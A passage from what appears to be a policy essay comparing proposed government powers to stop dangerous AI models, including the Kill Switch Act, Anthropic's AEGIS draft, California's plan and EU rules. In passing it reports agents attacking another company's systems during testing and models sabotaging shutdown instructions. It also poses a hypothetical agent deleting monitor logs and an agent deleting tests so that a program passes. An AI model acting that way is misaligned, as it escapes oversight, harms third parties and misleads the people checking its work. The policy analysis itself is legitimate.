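| Later investigation | A report to Congress, with no deadline | None reported | Compulsory, by the state's emergency office | None required for each order |

Only the European powers are in force. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described AEGIS as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. CalMatters reports that California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to create a "real shutdown authority". On 19 November, three members of Congress announced the outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

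Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025, would let ministers direct regulated organisations, including the operators of large data centres, to act against a cyber threat to national security. Some supporters of emergency powers over AI have tried to add them to the bill by amendment. An order to a data centre could stop a model even if its developer refused to help or had lost control of it.

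CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign approaches, warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. In a law that grants powers to stop an AI model, the definitions and scope determine which emergencies are covered.

The Kill Switch Act, for example, is stricter on companies than AEGIS in that it sets a much lower level of damage, but more lenient in that the damage must already have happened. Under AEGIS, it need only be imminent. If testers learned that a model was about to help someone finish a biological weapon, a judge could stop the model under AEGIS. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary might have to wait for ten people to die, unless the model had also resisted its developer in one of the listed ways.

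The Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed the June order either, because a person who tricks a model into finding software faults has not caused any of the incidents it lists. The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face attack that gave it momentum. Anadolu Agency points out that the bill's triggers exclude behaviour during structured testing, and the agents were in a test when they attacked. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's systems. Congress could close this gap by excluding only tests that stay within their controlled environment. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to outsiders, and one of the models in the incident was still in internal testing.

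California's plan comes closest to correcting the faults of the June order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. But officials would still decide when the danger had passed. A legislature could make them justify keeping an order in place by setting a time limit, like Pennsylvania's 21-day limit on a governor's emergency.

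The European Commission's powers are better suited to a compliance dispute than to an emergency. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and may first open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law sets no deadline for any of these steps, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop people elsewhere from using it.

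### One alarm under two designs

The Kill Switch Act and AEGIS differ most in who can stop a model, as a hypothetical case illustrates. A company runs an AI agent that maintains software for several hundred hospitals and power companies. At nine on a Friday evening, an engineer notices that the agent has been deleting entries from the log its monitors read. The agent may be hiding an intrusion into customers' systems or clearing disk space. She puts the chance of an intrusion at 20 per cent, and a full analysis of the logs will take until Monday.

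If there is an intrusion, it does $4 million of damage an hour until somebody stops the agent. If there isn't, stopping the agent costs its customers $500,000 an hour in failed updates and overtime.

In the first design, an official orders a shutdown at eleven that evening. The company asks her to reconsider, and she takes the full five days that the Kill Switch Act allows. In the second, nobody can stop the agent against the company's wishes until a judge, who by then has the log analysis, rules at nine on Monday morning. A third design, which none of the proposals adopts in exactly this form, lets the official act on Friday but ends her order on Monday morning unless a judge extends it. The losses below are in millions of dollars and assume that the body that decides last is always right.

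| Design | Loss if there is an intrusion | Loss if there is none | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's order, reconsidered after five days | 8 | 60 | 49.6 |
| Judge's order on Monday | 240 | 0 | 48 |
| Official's order, which lapses on Monday unless a judge extends it | 8 | 29 | 24.8 |

The official's order could leave hospitals without the agent for five days when it was only tidying a disk, while the judge's order could come after an intrusion has continued all weekend. The two orders have almost the same expected loss if the chance of intrusion is 20 per cent, and the official's order is better above about 21 per cent. If the official's order lapses on Monday unless a judge extends it, acting on Friday is worthwhile when the chance is above about 11 per cent. A prompt review therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, as it did in the two-period example.

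Judges can also work faster than this, as American courts grant urgent orders within hours. A correct ruling by 3 a.m. on Saturday would reduce the court design's expected loss to $4.8 million. But at that hour the judge would have only the engineer's suspicion and whatever the company chose to tell her. She would know no more than the official, and a second approval based on the same briefing prevents few mistakes.

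The wording of the trigger could matter more than the speed. Under the Kill Switch Act, deleting log entries might count as hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, and the official could then act before anyone had suffered damage. Under AEGIS, the danger must exceed $1 billion or threaten more than 50 people. At $4 million an hour, the intrusion would take more than ten days to reach $1 billion. Unless patients were also in danger, the judge might have to refuse the order on Monday even if the analysis confirmed the intrusion.

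The company itself could stop the agent. CalMatters describes California's stop power as meant for cases in which companies refuse to contain their systems. A company that expects a formal order has more reason to act first, so a stop power may help even if nobody uses it.

### Objections to giving governments this power

The Kill Switch Act's list of incidents is very broad. It includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, the definition, read literally, covers this, although nobody is in danger. The secretary's response must be proportionate, and she could restrict one account instead of the whole model. But this requirement limits only what she does after finding an incident, and a secretary who wanted to put pressure on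 a company could usually find one easily. Congress could require a risk of serious harm as well, but that would turn part of a fixed trigger back into an open standard.

The Act also sets no end date for an order. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident, what she ordered and which company received the order, but the Act sets no deadline for the report. America's national emergencies show how long a power can last if only the executive has to renew it. An expiry date would be an easy fix, since it would not slow down the first order. A company would still lose customers during a short shutdown, and none of the proposals is known to include compensation for a false alarm.

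Opponents can also argue that such powers are premature, because no AI incident has yet done catastrophic damage. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed by leading developers involved no damage over $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Opponents can add that a government with a stop power will look for occasions to use it, and that its mistakes could delay useful technology. The best reply is that the government stopped two models in June without any such law, so the realistic alternative to a stop power may be another secret letter. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off.

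That reply works only if the new law replaces the old methods. The Kill Switch Act leaves export control law as it is, so a government that found the Act's conditions inconvenient could still send a letter under that law. AEGIS would prevent that. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. But an agency might need its ordinary powers in an emergency that the draft does not cover.

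Other critics doubt that a stop order would work. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, thousands of other people may be running copies. A foreign developer can ignore the order unless it has business in the country. The Kill Switch Act's first trigger, a model's sabotage of an instruction to shut down, is also a problem because the secretary would be ordering the company to do something it had just tried and failed to do.

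Lieu answers that models with private weights are already breaking into other companies' systems, and that their owners can still restrict these models. The objection is sound, however, for models with published weights. Lieu's bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring finer controls, such as disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would reduce the risk that a sudden shutdown disrupts hospitals and power companies that depend on a model. With better controls over individual accounts, Anthropic might not have had to withdraw its models from Americans in June.

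Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that legislators have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AEGIS draft gives the clearest answers, but critics find them too favourable to developers. It reuses the figures that define a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, where they determine what companies must assess and report, which is a light burden. AEGIS would allow a model to be stopped only if the risk reached those figures, so a risk of 40 deaths would not be enough.

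Business Today reports that the danger must also come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic says the draft is based on the framework it published in June, which also gave priority to automated research that could accelerate those three dangers. On the reported terms, the government could not stop a model because of such research alone. California's report, by contrast, would let the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

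Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. But he thought it was weaker than the Frontier Act, a competing bill on federal oversight of frontier AI that U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a law that makes its models hard to stop, but it also has recent experience of why limits on the government's power to stop them might be needed. Days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A judge and a high threshold each provide some of that protection, but a high threshold protects a careless company as much as one that officials dislike. Congress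 could keep the judge and lower the threshold, which would answer the complaint about June without making the government wait for a catastrophe.

AEGIS also relies heavily on outside evaluators, who must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they find an imminent risk of the listed kinds. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The California report suggests that the state could assign evaluators itself. It also proposes shortening the deadline for companies to report critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

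Congress could make such a system impossible by passing AEGIS, which would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's position in June was that states should keep their full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Under that position, whether AEGIS should override state rules depends on whether the draft is strong enough. The reported list of overridden rules does not include stop orders, so California might keep a power to shut down a model but lose the reports and audits its officials would need to decide when to use it.
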